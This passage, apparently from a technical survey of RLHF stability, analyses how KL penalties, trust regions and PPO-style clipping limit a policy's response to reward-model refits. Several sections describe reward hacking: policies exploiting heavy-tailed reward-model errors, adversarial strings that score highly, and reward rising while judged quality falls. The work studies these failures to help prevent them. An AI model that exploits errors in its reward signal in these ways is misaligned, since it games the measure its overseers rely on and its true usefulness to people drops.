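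The next batch of 20,000 comparisons includes about 5,000 between verse and prose. If raters are indifferent between the two, the refit makes another large change in score, this time correcting the error by removing verse's lead, and the policy returns to one verse answer in 10,000. A developer who discards old data at each refit will then have only about four verse answers again, and one label could again give verse a large lead by mistake. Pooling the data from all turns, as Wolf and colleagues did, keeps the 5,000 informative pairs. A policy that writes almost nothing but verse also produces few informative pairs, because a comparison between two verse answers does not show how verse compares with prose.

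Another option is to subtract an uncertainty penalty from the score of each poorly covered answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that this makes the policy unlikely to choose such answers, so large changes in their scores matter less. However, their upper bound on the probability of choosing such an answer is proportional to the number of possible answers. A language model has so many that the bound is uninformative unless the penalty is more than a thousand times β.

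### Local sensitivity

The approximation for small score changes, under which each probability moves by π(y)(h(y) − h̄)/β, where h̄ is the average of h, also gives the effect on any quantity of interest f(y), such as an answer's length. Multiplying each change in probability by f(y) and adding up over all answers gives

change in the average of f ≈ Cov(f, h)/β,

where Cov is the covariance under the current policy. Suppose answer lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words and a refit adds 0.02 points for every extra 100 words. The covariance of length and score change is 2, so at β = 0.05 the average answer grows by about 40 words. A developer can estimate this before retraining, by scoring a sample of the current policy's answers with the old and new reward models.

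The formula also shows when further optimization does harm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned reward as w times an answer's true acceptability plus (1 − w) times a spurious feature. Weakening the penalty a little changes average acceptability in proportion to the covariance between acceptability and the reward, which is w Var(acceptability) + (1 − w) Cov(acceptability, spurious feature). If acceptability and the spurious feature have a negative enough covariance, average acceptability falls even though the average reward rises. The paper gives an example with two answers in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate, although the reward looks predictive on the training data.

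To apply the formula to a choice between A and B, let f be 1 for A and 0 for B. If A has probability p, a small change in A's reward lead over B changes p at a rate of p(1 − p)/β per point. This rate is the local sensitivity in the table below, which uses β = 0.1 and a refit that lowers A's lead by one point.

| A's lead before refit | A's share before refit | Local sensitivity per point | A's share after refit |
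|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5 | 0.005% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 1.05 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 0.066 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 99.995% | 0.0005 | 50% |

In the last row, the local sensitivity predicts that A will lose about 0.05 percentage points, but A loses 50. The policy starts in a region where it barely responds to reward changes, and the refit moves it to the tie, where it responds most. A low measured sensitivity therefore does not guarantee that the worst-case response is small. To rule out a large response, the developer also needs to know that no plausible refit can close the gap between the leading answers and their rivals.

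### Heavy-tailed errors

The chain of constants assumes bounded rewards, as does much of the theory. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) names this assumption as the main limitation of its results. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine what a KL penalty can achieve without it. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat the learned reward as the sum of an answer's true utility and an error, and ask how often the error is extreme.

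A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa and colleagues consider a reference policy whose answers have heavy-tailed rewards with a finite average. They prove that for any reward target and any positive limit on KL divergence from the reference, some policy has an average reward above the target and a divergence below the limit.

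The construction raises the total probability of all answers with rewards above a threshold t to a = c/t, for some constant c, while keeping their relative proportions. These answers then contribute at least c to the average reward. If their total probability under the reference policy was q, the KL divergence is approximately a ln(a/q). When the reward distribution has a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

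For example, suppose rewards are at least 1 and exceed t with probability 1/t³. Answers with rewards above t then average 1.5t. With c = 10, the average reward rises by about 15 points in every row below.

| Threshold t | Share above t, reference | Share above t, new policy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10^15 | 0.01% | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10^21 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 |

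If rewards exceeded t with probability e^(−t) instead, the same construction would raise the average reward by about 10 points, but the divergence would stay near 10 at all three thresholds.

If true utility is light-tailed, a policy with near-zero KL divergence from the reference model must have nearly the same average utility as that model. When heavy-tailed errors dominate the reward, some of these policies therefore have arbitrarily high reward but no more utility than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. This part of their argument does not require the error to be independent of utility.

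If there are infinitely many possible answers and their rewards have a heavy upper tail, the normalizing sum Z in the formula for the best policy is infinite, so no best policy exists at any β. A real language model's answers have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them and their rewards have a maximum. The smoothness bound then holds, but Δ may be very large. If a refit corrects a score from 1,000 to 1, Δ is at least 999, and the linear bound gives no information unless β exceeds about 500.

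Kwa and colleagues caution that the low-divergence policies are only one family of high-reward policies. Training with a fixed β might well find others, whose reward and divergence both grow. They worry more about methods that hold the divergence at a target, like the controller Ziegler and colleagues used. Once reward is large, a policy trained this way gains more by making its rare errors more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

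### Where the penalty helps

Results are better when tails are light. Kwa and colleagues prove that the best policy's average utility grows without limit as β falls toward zero if utility and error are independent and light-tailed, utility has no upper limit, and the reward has a continuous distribution. The covariance formula shows why in a simple case where utility and error are independent and normally distributed under the reference, each with a standard deviation of 1. The covariance of utility with the reward is then 1, so the best policy's average utility is 1/β above the reference's. The average error rises by the same amount. At β = 0.5, the reward rises by 4 points, half of that gain is in utility, and the KL divergence is 4.

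*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the gain in reward is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence when the reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Quadrupling the divergence therefore doubles this bound, whatever the training algorithm. With exponential tails, the bound grows in proportion to the divergence itself.

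Independence between error and utility is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. But if a developer keeps only answers with a reward above a very high threshold, nearly all of them have utility between −1 and 1, because a very high reward is much more likely to come from a large error than from exceptional utility. In earlier experiments, optimizing a reward model eventually lowered true utility. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this general kind of dependence explains those results, even though the reward models they tested appeared light-tailed.

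In *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum discussion of the result, one commenter expected utility and error to have similarly heavy tails, and argued that almost any outcome is possible if the two aren't independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and classifies the effect by its strength. The theorem on heavy tails is therefore best read as a proof that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a good policy, rather than as a prediction of how a given training run will end.

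### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous. Since sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for high-scoring strings directly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, and the chat model would almost never write it. A policy that used the string 1 percent of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward at a KL divergence of 13.35, which is very little reward for that much divergence. They searched only a tiny fraction of possible strings, so others may score higher.

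Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but they also ran a stronger search. They trained a policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by passing tokens directly to it, without requiring the text to make sense. Under a KL penalty, the distribution of rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The target reward kept rising, while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. The attack is artificial, since the reward model did not see the prompt, but it shows that a reward model's tail on the reference policy's answers can be a poor predictor of its tail after optimization.

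### Bounding the reward

The most direct remedy is to bound each answer's reward. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) subtract a reference answer's score from the score of the policy's answer and apply the S-shaped Bradley-Terry curve to the difference. The result is the reward model's estimate of how often the policy's answer would beat the reference answer. It lies between 0 and 1, so no refit can change any reward by more than 1.

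The curve also removes the exponential factor in the apology example. If the reference answer has no apology, the shaped reward of an answer with one is its win rate. With 1,000 comparisons, one extra win raises the reward by 0.001, whether the count goes from 500 to 501 or from 990 to 991. Thin coverage is still a problem, because with only four comparisons one extra win raises the reward by 0.25.

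Even when rewards are confined to a range of 1, a refit can change the policy sharply at a typical β. In the worst case, the refit raises some rewards from 0 to 1 and lowers others from 1 to 0, so the span of the change is 2. The largest possible shift in the policy is then tanh(1/(2β)), which is 0.76 at β = 0.5 and 0.9999 at β = 0.1. Limiting the shift to 0.10 for every possible refit would require a β of about 5. At that β, the reward could multiply the odds between two answers by at most 1.22, so the policy could learn little from it.

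In practice, some ways of bounding rewards have helped. Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO and used a larger language model to compare its answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. After adjustment for length, the policy trained on raw rewards won 0.1 percent of comparisons. The policy trained with the S-shaped curve won 70.8 percent, and the one trained on rewards rescaled between a running minimum and maximum won 67.0 percent. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average produced no wins. The clipping limits move as the policy's scores rise, which may have contributed to this failure, but the running minimum and maximum also move.

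Bounding the reward helped less with the GRPO algorithm than with PPO. Fu and colleagues take this as support for their view that bounding helps partly because it makes rewards easier for the critic, a network that PPO trains alongside the policy, to predict. Their results are evidence that bounding can stabilize training, but they do not measure how far the policy moves after a refit.

The bound must apply to each answer's reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that if a developer bounds only the average reward, a policy can approach that bound through a few extreme answers while its KL divergence stays near zero. They also warn that bounding can introduce errors when true utility is heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

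### Changing the penalty

Another remedy is to replace the KL divergence with a measure that responds more strongly to rare answers, such as the *Rényi divergence* of order 2. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio between the new policy and the reference, whereas the Rényi divergence takes the logarithm of the average ratio. In the power-law example above, the Rényi divergence rises from 11.5 to 16.1 to 20.7 as the threshold increases, while the KL divergence falls toward zero.

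Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits the gain in average reward, for a broad family of reward tails that includes many heavy ones. The family excludes power laws, but at order 2 the gain is limited whenever the reference rewards have finite variance. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, it is at most the standard deviation of those rewards times the square root of e^D − 1, where D is the order-2 divergence.

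To test the idea, they made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising their size to a power as high as 10, which preserves the order of the answers. A second, stronger reward model judged the results. Under a KL penalty, the judge's scores rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference, whereas under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 they mostly rose and leveled off. The Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises, and the KL divergence corresponds to order 1. Since all runs used a coefficient of 1, the Rényi penalties were at least as strong as the KL penalty for any given policy. This extra strength may explain part of the improvement.

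A Rényi penalty can also bring back the jump that the KL penalty removed. Suppose the reference uses A 1 percent of the time and the penalty is the Rényi divergence of order 2, with a coefficient of 1. The best policy uses A 3.5 percent of the time when A leads by 4.70 points, and every time when it leads by 4.71. This happens because, with the logarithm in the divergence, each further increase in A's share adds less to the penalty once A is well above its reference probability. With a KL penalty that has the same coefficient, A's share would be about 53 percent at both leads.

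Removing the logarithm restores the smooth response. The *chi-squared divergence* is the average, under the reference, of the squared difference between the probability ratio and 1. A penalty of β/2 times this divergence has curvature β when distance is the sum of absolute differences in probability, again by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The general argument for strongly convex regularizers then gives a limit of Δ/(2β), the same as for the KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty also limits how much a policy can gain from rare, extreme rewards, but it does not reduce Δ.

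## Why trust regions and clipping limit each step but not the whole response

A trust region limits the size of each update, whereas a penalty only discourages large moves. This limit does not ensure that the policy responds in proportion to changes in reward, as the refit loop requires. A tiny change in reward can still reverse the direction of an update, and a long series of small updates can take the policy almost anywhere. PPO's clipping, the most common method, does not reliably keep even a single update within its limit.

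### Penalties and constraints

Suppose a developer maximizes expected reward among all policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most δ, without subtracting a penalty. The best policy usually lies at the edge of this region, because moving further from the reference would raise the expected reward. This policy again has the form π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, but β is now whatever value makes the divergence equal δ. Multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies β by 10, so the policy stays the same.

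With two styles, a reference policy that uses them equally and δ = 0.1, the best policy uses A 72 percent of the time if A leads by 0.001 in reward, and 28 percent if A trails by 0.001. The total variation distance between these two policies is 0.44, and it stays 0.44 even if the lead is a millionth. The constrained policy therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, like the pure maximizer. A fixed KL penalty with β = 1.06 also gives 72 percent when A leads by 1 point, but only 50.02 percent when A leads by 0.001.

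The constraint does limit the size of the jump. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two policies is at most the square root of half their KL divergence. Two policies in the region are therefore at most √(2δ) apart, or 0.45 when δ is 0.1, however much the reward changes. By contrast, a fixed penalty guarantees that a small change in reward causes only a small change in the policy, but a large enough change in reward can move the policy all the way from one answer to another.

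A constrained policy reacts more abruptly when the rewards vary less. For small δ, the implied β is approximately the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy, divided by √(2δ). With a separate limit for each prompt, the policy can jump at every tie. If a developer instead limits only the average divergence over many prompts, all the prompts share one implied β, and a near-tie on one prompt causes no jump as long as rewards vary enough on the others.

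Some methods that look like penalties behave like constraints because they adjust for the scale of the reward. The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used is one example. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar rule for β, the coefficient of a penalty on divergence from the previous policy. The rule halves β when an update's divergence falls below two thirds of a target and doubles it when the divergence exceeds one and a half times the target. Dividing all rewards by 1,000 would shrink the updates at first, but about ten halvings of β would restore them. The initial β hardly matters in practice because the rule corrects it quickly.

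The GRPO algorithm can have the same effect through the reward. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt. As *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes, it then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers in a group are A and half are B, each A answer gets +1 and each B answer gets −1, whether A's original reward is higher by 0.001 or by 1. A KL penalty with a fixed β therefore has no fixed size relative to the original rewards, and the bound of Δ/(2β) no longer applies to them.

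### The TRPO step

The best-known trust region method for neural networks comes from Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. The method, TRPO for short, works with *advantages*. An action's advantage is how much its long-run value exceeds the average for the current policy in the same situation. From data collected under the old policy, a developer can estimate how a new policy would perform, but the estimate becomes less reliable as the policies diverge. Schulman and colleagues prove that

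true performance ≥ estimated performance − C × (largest KL divergence in any state),

where C = 4Mγ/(1 − γ)² and M is the largest advantage in absolute value. The right-hand side equals the old policy's performance if the policy does not change, so an update that maximizes it can never make performance worse.

This result supports a penalty, but not one with a fixed β. C is proportional to M, so multiplying all rewards by 10 also multiplies the penalty by 10 and leaves the update unchanged. But at γ = 0.99, C is about 39,600M, which would allow only very small steps. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a limit of δ = 0.01 on the average KL divergence of the new policy from the old one. They average under the old policy when computing the divergence, which changes the 72 percent in the example above to 71.

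TRPO approximates the best step within this limit. Let g be the gradient of estimated performance, and let F be a matrix that measures how quickly the KL divergence grows as the parameters change. The step is

√(2δ / (gᵀF⁻¹g)) × F⁻¹g.

If all rewards double, F⁻¹g doubles and the square root halves, so the step stays the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the step uses the whole KL budget, and that its length depends on the shape of the trust region and not on a learning rate. A final search shortens the step only if the full step would break the limit or fail to improve the estimate. If the policy starts evenly split between two styles, one step raises the share of the style with the higher reward to 57 percent, however small its lead.

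This insensitivity to scale helps learning. Schulman and colleagues compared TRPO with the older natural gradient method, which moves in the same direction but multiplies F⁻¹g by a fixed number, so its steps shrink with the gradient. TRPO solved all four control tasks, while the natural gradient, even with a tuned multiplier, learned only the two easier ones and could not make a simulated hopper or walker move forward. Taking full-sized steps on weak signals speeds up learning when those signals are correct, but in a refit loop a weak signal may come from chance variation in the latest batch of labels.

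### How small steps add up

With δ = 0.01, Pinsker's inequality limits one step to a total variation distance of 0.071. These limits add across steps, so after 15 steps the total exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, and no longer constrains the policy. Schulman and colleagues ran 200 updates in their experiments with simulated robots and 500 on Atari games.

Ten updates can raise A's share from 50 to 99 percent if A stays ahead and every update uses its full allowance, even when A's lead is only 0.001. The policy is then almost a pure maximizer, even though each update was small.

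Refitting more often limits how far the policy can follow a mistaken score. With five updates between refits, the policy can move by at most 0.35. But frequent refitting alone does not make the loop settle. Suppose the developer refits after every full-sized step in the two-style loop, where each style's score falls with use. A policy that starts out using A 53.5 percent of the time then keeps alternating between 46.5 and 53.5 percent. The strength k of the raters' reaction makes no difference, because the step depends only on which style scores higher.

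#### Penalties with a moving reference

Small steps also add up when a developer uses a KL penalty but replaces the reference with the latest policy. Suppose the reward stays the same and each round of training reaches its optimum. The first round multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r(y)/β), apart from the normalizing sum. The second round starts from the result and multiplies by the same factor again. After n rounds,

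πₙ(y) is proportional to π₀(y) exp(n r(y)/β).

After n rounds, the policy is exactly the one that a single round would produce with a penalty strength of β/n. For example, if β is 0.5 and A's reward leads by 0.1, one round raises A's share from 50 to 55 percent. Ten rounds raise it to 88 percent, as one round with β = 0.05 would, and fifty rounds raise it to 99.995 percent. The limit on rare answers weakens in the same way. If a change in reward of up to 0.1 persists, it can multiply an answer's probability by at most an extra factor of 1.5 in one round, but by up to 55 over ten rounds.

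With a fixed reference, the optimal policy changes only when the reward does, but with a moving reference, the policy keeps changing until all the answers it still produces have the same score. If refits change the reward between rounds, the final policy depends on the sum of all the rewards so far. A reward error that lasts one round therefore still affects the policy after the developer corrects it, unless a later error cancels it.

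Several training recipes use moving references. ProRL, NVIDIA's 2025 recipe for long reinforcement learning runs, periodically resets the reference to a recent copy of the policy. Nine resets make ten rounds, so the nominal β could overstate the restraint on the whole run by a factor of up to ten. The factor is smaller if the rounds end before the policy reaches its optimum. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi k1.5 and k2.5 also used a penalty of this general kind, based on the squared logarithm of the probability ratio between the current policy and the policy that generated the data.

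A moving average, like the one Asghari and colleagues used, produces the same drift more gradually. If each update moves the reference's log-odds 1 percent of the way toward the optimal policy's, then 100 updates shift the reference about as much as one full reset.

A developer can combine a trust region with a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, as in the GRPO objective given by Li and colleagues. If the rewards keep their scale and training runs to completion, the penalty determines the final policy and the trust region affects only how training reaches it. If the developer drops the penalty, as in the recipes Lambert described, nothing in the objective stops training short of the highest available reward.

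### What PPO's clipping does

TRPO's calculations are expensive for large networks. PPO replaces them with a simpler objective and ordinary gradient steps. The developer collects a batch of actions from the current policy and then makes several updates on the same batch. For each action, let ρ be its probability under the changing policy divided by its probability when the old policy chose it, and let u be its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

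min(ρu, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) u).

The first term, ρu, uses actions that the old policy chose to estimate how well the new policy would do. The second term is the same estimate after clip() raises any ratio below 1 − c to 1 − c and lowers any ratio above 1 + c to 1 + c. Taking the lower of the two terms makes the estimate pessimistic. Here is the result for four actions when c is 0.2.

| Advantage u | Ratio ρ | ρu | Clipped term | Objective | Gradient's effect on the probability |
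|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises it |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers it |

The gradient is zero once the probability of a good action has risen by more than 20 percent, or that of a bad action has fallen by more than 20 percent. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the gradient remains and corrects it.

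Clipping stops rewarding changes beyond the limit, but it doesn't reverse a change that has already gone too far. Every ratio is 1 at the start of each batch, so clipping has no effect on the first update. Suppose style A is better and the first update is too large, raising A's probability from 50 to 75 percent. The ratio is then 1.5, well outside the range, but the objective is the same as it would be at 60 percent, so nothing pulls the policy back.

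A ratio can also leave the range after its own gradient has become zero. All actions share the network's parameters, so an update that makes one answer more likely changes the probabilities of others. Optimizers with momentum, such as Adam, also keep moving the parameters for a while in the direction of earlier gradients.

Like TRPO, clipping is insensitive to the size of the reward. If a policy uses two styles, A and B, equally often, the clipped objective is highest when A's share is at least 60 percent if A leads, or at most 40 percent if it trails, regardless of the size of the gap. The increase allowed before clipping takes effect also grows with A's share. If the policy moves exactly to the upper limit in each round, A's share rises from 50 to 60, 72 and then 86 percent. In the next round the limit is above 100 percent, so clipping no longer removes the incentive to use A more often.

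Clipping can still help a lot in practice. Schulman, Wolski et al. tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average score was −0.39. Clipping with c = 0.2 scored 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best adjustable KL penalty and 0.72 for the best fixed one, both relative to the previous policy. Because the experiment measured final performance, it is evidence that clipping prevents destructive updates, but it doesn't show that clipping keeps every ratio within its range.

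Wang, He and Tan argued in 2020, as Yao and colleagues recount, that clipping neither strictly limits the ratio nor enforces a well-defined limit on divergence. Their alternative, Truly PPO, reverses the incentive when the KL divergence grows too large. *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) cites 2020 work by Engstrom and colleagues as evidence that PPO is sensitive to implementation details.

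### Ratios and probability mass

Even perfectly enforced clipping would limit the wrong quantity for a language model. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the identity that the total variation distance between the old and new next-token distributions is half the average of |ρ − 1| under the old policy. PPO checks |ρ − 1| only for the token sampled from the old policy. This single-sample estimate of the average is noisy and depends heavily on the token's original probability.

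Clipping depends on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so it is loose on common tokens and strict on rare ones. If a common token falls from 99 to 80 percent, its ratio is 0.81, which is within the usual range even though 19 percent of the probability has moved to other tokens. If a rare token rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, its ratio is 100, which is far outside the range even though less than 0.1 percent of the probability has moved.

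Widening the clipping range enough to let unlikely tokens rise quickly removes the upper limit on likely ones. Li and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 8 percent, which PPO with c = 0.2 allows to rise by only 1.6 percentage points. To let it rise by 40 points, c would have to be about 5, and the upper limit would no longer constrain a token that already has a probability of 80 percent.

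BandPO gives each token its own clipping range. The developer sets a limit on the divergence between the old and new distributions, and the method calculates the highest and lowest probability the token could have within that limit. These extremes occur when all the other tokens keep their relative proportions, so the calculation has one unknown instead of one for each token in the vocabulary. The table compares fixed clipping at c = 0.2 with the range given by a KL limit of 0.1.

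| Token's old probability | Change | Limit under fixed clipping | Limit under KL of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Rise | 9.6% | 25% |
| 99% | Fall | 79% | 87% |

Li and colleagues report that models with 3 to 8 billion parameters score higher on mathematics benchmarks with BandPO than with fixed clipping. BandPO moves the limits but still clips the ratio at them, so no gradient pushes the ratio back when an update overshoots a limit.

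The changes allowed by limits on single tokens also compound over the length of an answer. If each of 100 tokens becomes 20 percent more likely, the complete answer becomes about 83 million times more likely. By contrast, the bound for a fixed KL penalty applies to complete answers and does not weaken with length.

Qi and colleagues adapt TRPO's guarantee of improvement to answers of up to T tokens. If no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value, and D is the largest total variation distance at any token position, the estimated gain can be wrong by up to 2T(T − 1)D². The true gain or loss cannot exceed 2, so for answers of 1,000 tokens the guarantee rules something out only if D is below about 0.001. They also prove a version that depends on the sum of the average distances at each position, which is better for long answers because most tokens barely change. Even this version requires an average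 distance per token below 0.0005 to rule anything out. They chose the thresholds in their experiments, 0.15 to 0.2, by testing rather than from the theorem.

### Experiments with divergence limits

DPPO, a method from Qi and colleagues, replaces PPO's test of the ratio with a test of divergence. It removes a token's gradient if the estimated divergence already exceeds a threshold and the update would move the token's probability further from its old value. The simplest version compares only the sampled token's old and new probabilities. With a threshold of 0.15, it would stop the fall from 99 to 80 percent at 84 percent, but it would allow the rare token to become 100 times more likely. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

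Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should approach perfect accuracy. DPPO came close, but methods without a trust region collapsed despite very small learning rates. The choice of old policy also mattered. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities, even from identical parameters. When the researchers measured divergence from the training software's probabilities instead of those that had generated the answers, DPPO collapsed too.

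They then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent collapse. It was enough to block updates that lowered the probability of a token in a poorly rewarded answer by more than 0.5, which made up at most 0.5 percent of all updates. Blocking only drops of more than 0.8 did not prevent collapse. This suggests that a few large shifts away from likely tokens cause much of the instability, and ratio clipping restricts these shifts least.

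Another experiment, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, tested how strict clipping of rare tokens affects learning. Removing the clipping limits for tokens with probabilities below 10 percent made learning considerably faster. Removing only the upper limit helped little. Removing only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but performance later fell as the policy's entropy collapsed and its probability became concentrated on too few tokens. In a related 4-billion-parameter model, the tokens that clipping affected most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words that organize an argument, such as "Wait" and "Since".

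In five larger mathematics experiments, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and ended with better results than GRPO with clipping, which collapsed in one experiment. The rewards came from checking answers, so there was no reward model to refit. Qi and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the scores of a learned reward model, which is closer to RLHF. They evaluated that model with AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers.

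| | Reward at step 150 | Reward at step 450 | AlpacaEval win rate at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 59.4% |
| GRPO | 36.7 | 45.2 | 77.1% |
| DPPO | 51.3 | 70.3 | 80.9% |

After step 150, the reward kept rising but length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates fell, which Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. A well-designed trust region made training more efficient, but it did not stop the policy from exploiting the reward model. None of these experiments changed the reward slightly and measured how much the policy changed, so they are evidence about stable learning rather than low sensitivity to reward.

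### Methods that pull the policy back

DPPO removes gradients at its limit, as PPO does, so it also fails to correct an update that overshoots. Yao and colleagues replace the abrupt cutoff with a quadratic penalty on the change in each sampled token's probability. If μ is the token's old probability, π its new one and u its advantage, their method, DRPO, maximizes the average of

ρu − |u| μ(ρ − 1)²/(2δ).

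Setting the derivative to zero gives the best new probability for a token considered on its own:

π = μ + δ if u is positive, and π = μ − δ if u is negative.

Beyond this point the gradient reverses and pulls the policy back. But the target depends only on the sign of the advantage. A token with an advantage of 0.001 has the same target as one with an advantage of 1, and if the advantage falls to −0.001, the target jumps by 2δ. This happens because the penalty is scaled by |u|. Without that factor, the best change in probability would be δu, which is proportional to the advantage and so has a finite Lipschitz constant.

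Yao and colleagues tested this change on two models, with rewards from checking mathematical answers. Removing |u| lowered accuracy and made training less stable. They argue that without |u|, tokens with small advantages are restrained too much and those with large advantages too little, and that noise in the advantages affects the limit. Their results suggest that two kinds of stability conflict, because a rule that ignores the size of the advantage can help a network learn from a fixed reward but also lets a tiny change in that reward reverse an update.

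The main DRPO experiments covered six combinations of model and numerical precision. DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the other methods in all six. Training without any trust region lost accuracy in three, including one drop from 25 to 17 percent. A plain KL penalty toward the policy that generated the data did worse than DRPO every time. Because that policy changes during training, the comparison provides little evidence about a penalty toward a fixed reference.

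The reason DRPO works is less clear. Yao and colleagues mainly credit the correction of tokens that have gone beyond the limit, and in a separate test, applying the penalty only to those tokens worked about as well as applying it to all. But the main runs set δ to 12.5, a limit no token can reach because a probability cannot change by more than 1. According to their formula, the penalty then changes the weight on each token's gradient by at most 8 percent and never reverses it, so DRPO only slightly favors updates that return toward the old policy.

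TROLL enforces a limit more directly by replacing the network's distribution for each next token with the closest distribution whose KL divergence from the old policy is within the limit. The replacement blends the log-probabilities of the network's distribution and the old policy's, with more weight on the old policy the further apart the two are. A full vocabulary can exceed 100,000 tokens, but Becker and colleagues found that 5 to 10 tokens usually hold more than 99.99 percent of the probability, so the calculation can leave out the rest. Unlike clipping, TROLL preserves gradients for tokens that reach the limit.

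Becker and colleagues report that TROLL improves on clipping by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points on mathematics and 7 to 18 points on programming. Some models that failed to train with clipping trained stably with TROLL. However, the exact limit applies to the replacement distribution, which exists only during training. The developer deploys the network's own output, which can still exceed the limit. An additional penalty pulls this output toward the replacement but does not guarantee that it stays within the limit. The limit is also measured from the policy that generated the latest data, so it moves with the policy from one round to the next.

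## Whether trained networks inherit the guarantee

The smoothness bound applies to the exact optimum of a penalized objective, but developers deploy a network trained toward that optimum for a limited time, using sampled gradients and often a rescaled reward. Small errors weaken the bound by a known amount. However, some standard parts of training change the objective, and trained models have changed in ways that the formula for the optimum does not predict.

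### How close a trained policy must be

Zhang and colleagues give a condition under which an approximate optimum keeps a guarantee. Suppose that every answer's log-probability under the trained policy is within η of its value under the exact optimum, both before and after a refit. The log-probability of any answer then moves by at most 2Δ/β + 2η. Under the same condition, the argument from log-odds gives

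total variation distance ≤ tanh(span(h)/(4β) + η).

The η term stays the same size even when the change in reward shrinks. If η is 0.1, two runs on identical rewards can differ by 0.10, so the result no longer implies a finite Lipschitz constant. Errors also add up across tokens. If each token's log-probability is off by 0.001, the log-probability of a 1,000-token answer can be off by 1, which makes the bound at least tanh(1), or about 0.76.

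A developer can partly check whether a training run has reached the exact optimum, where β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − r(y) has the same value for every possible answer y to a given prompt. If the value varies among sampled answers, the run has not reached the optimum. Matching values in a sample don't prove that it has, because answers outside the sample could have different values.

Another approach is to measure how far the policy's objective falls short of its best possible value. This shortfall, s, is β times the policy's KL divergence from the optimal policy, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance between the two policies is at most √(s/(2β)). At β = 0.05, a shortfall of 0.001 points allows a distance of up to 0.10. But measuring s requires the best possible value, β ln Z, and Zhang and colleagues note that Z is hard to compute because it sums over all answers.

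Estimating Z from samples of the reference policy can fail badly. Suppose β is 0.05 and an answer that the reference policy gives with probability one in a million scores 0.69 points above the rest. The optimal policy would give that answer about half the time, but a set of 10,000 samples from the reference policy would miss it 99 percent of the time. A policy that never gave the answer would then appear optimal, although its total variation distance from the optimum is about 0.5.

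Ziegler and colleagues compared PPO with an estimated optimum on an artificial task where a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. Policies trained on 2 million sampled answers fell short of the estimated optimum, and longer training brought them closer. This is evidence about average reward, but it does not bound the error on individual answers.

### Rewards rescaled within a group

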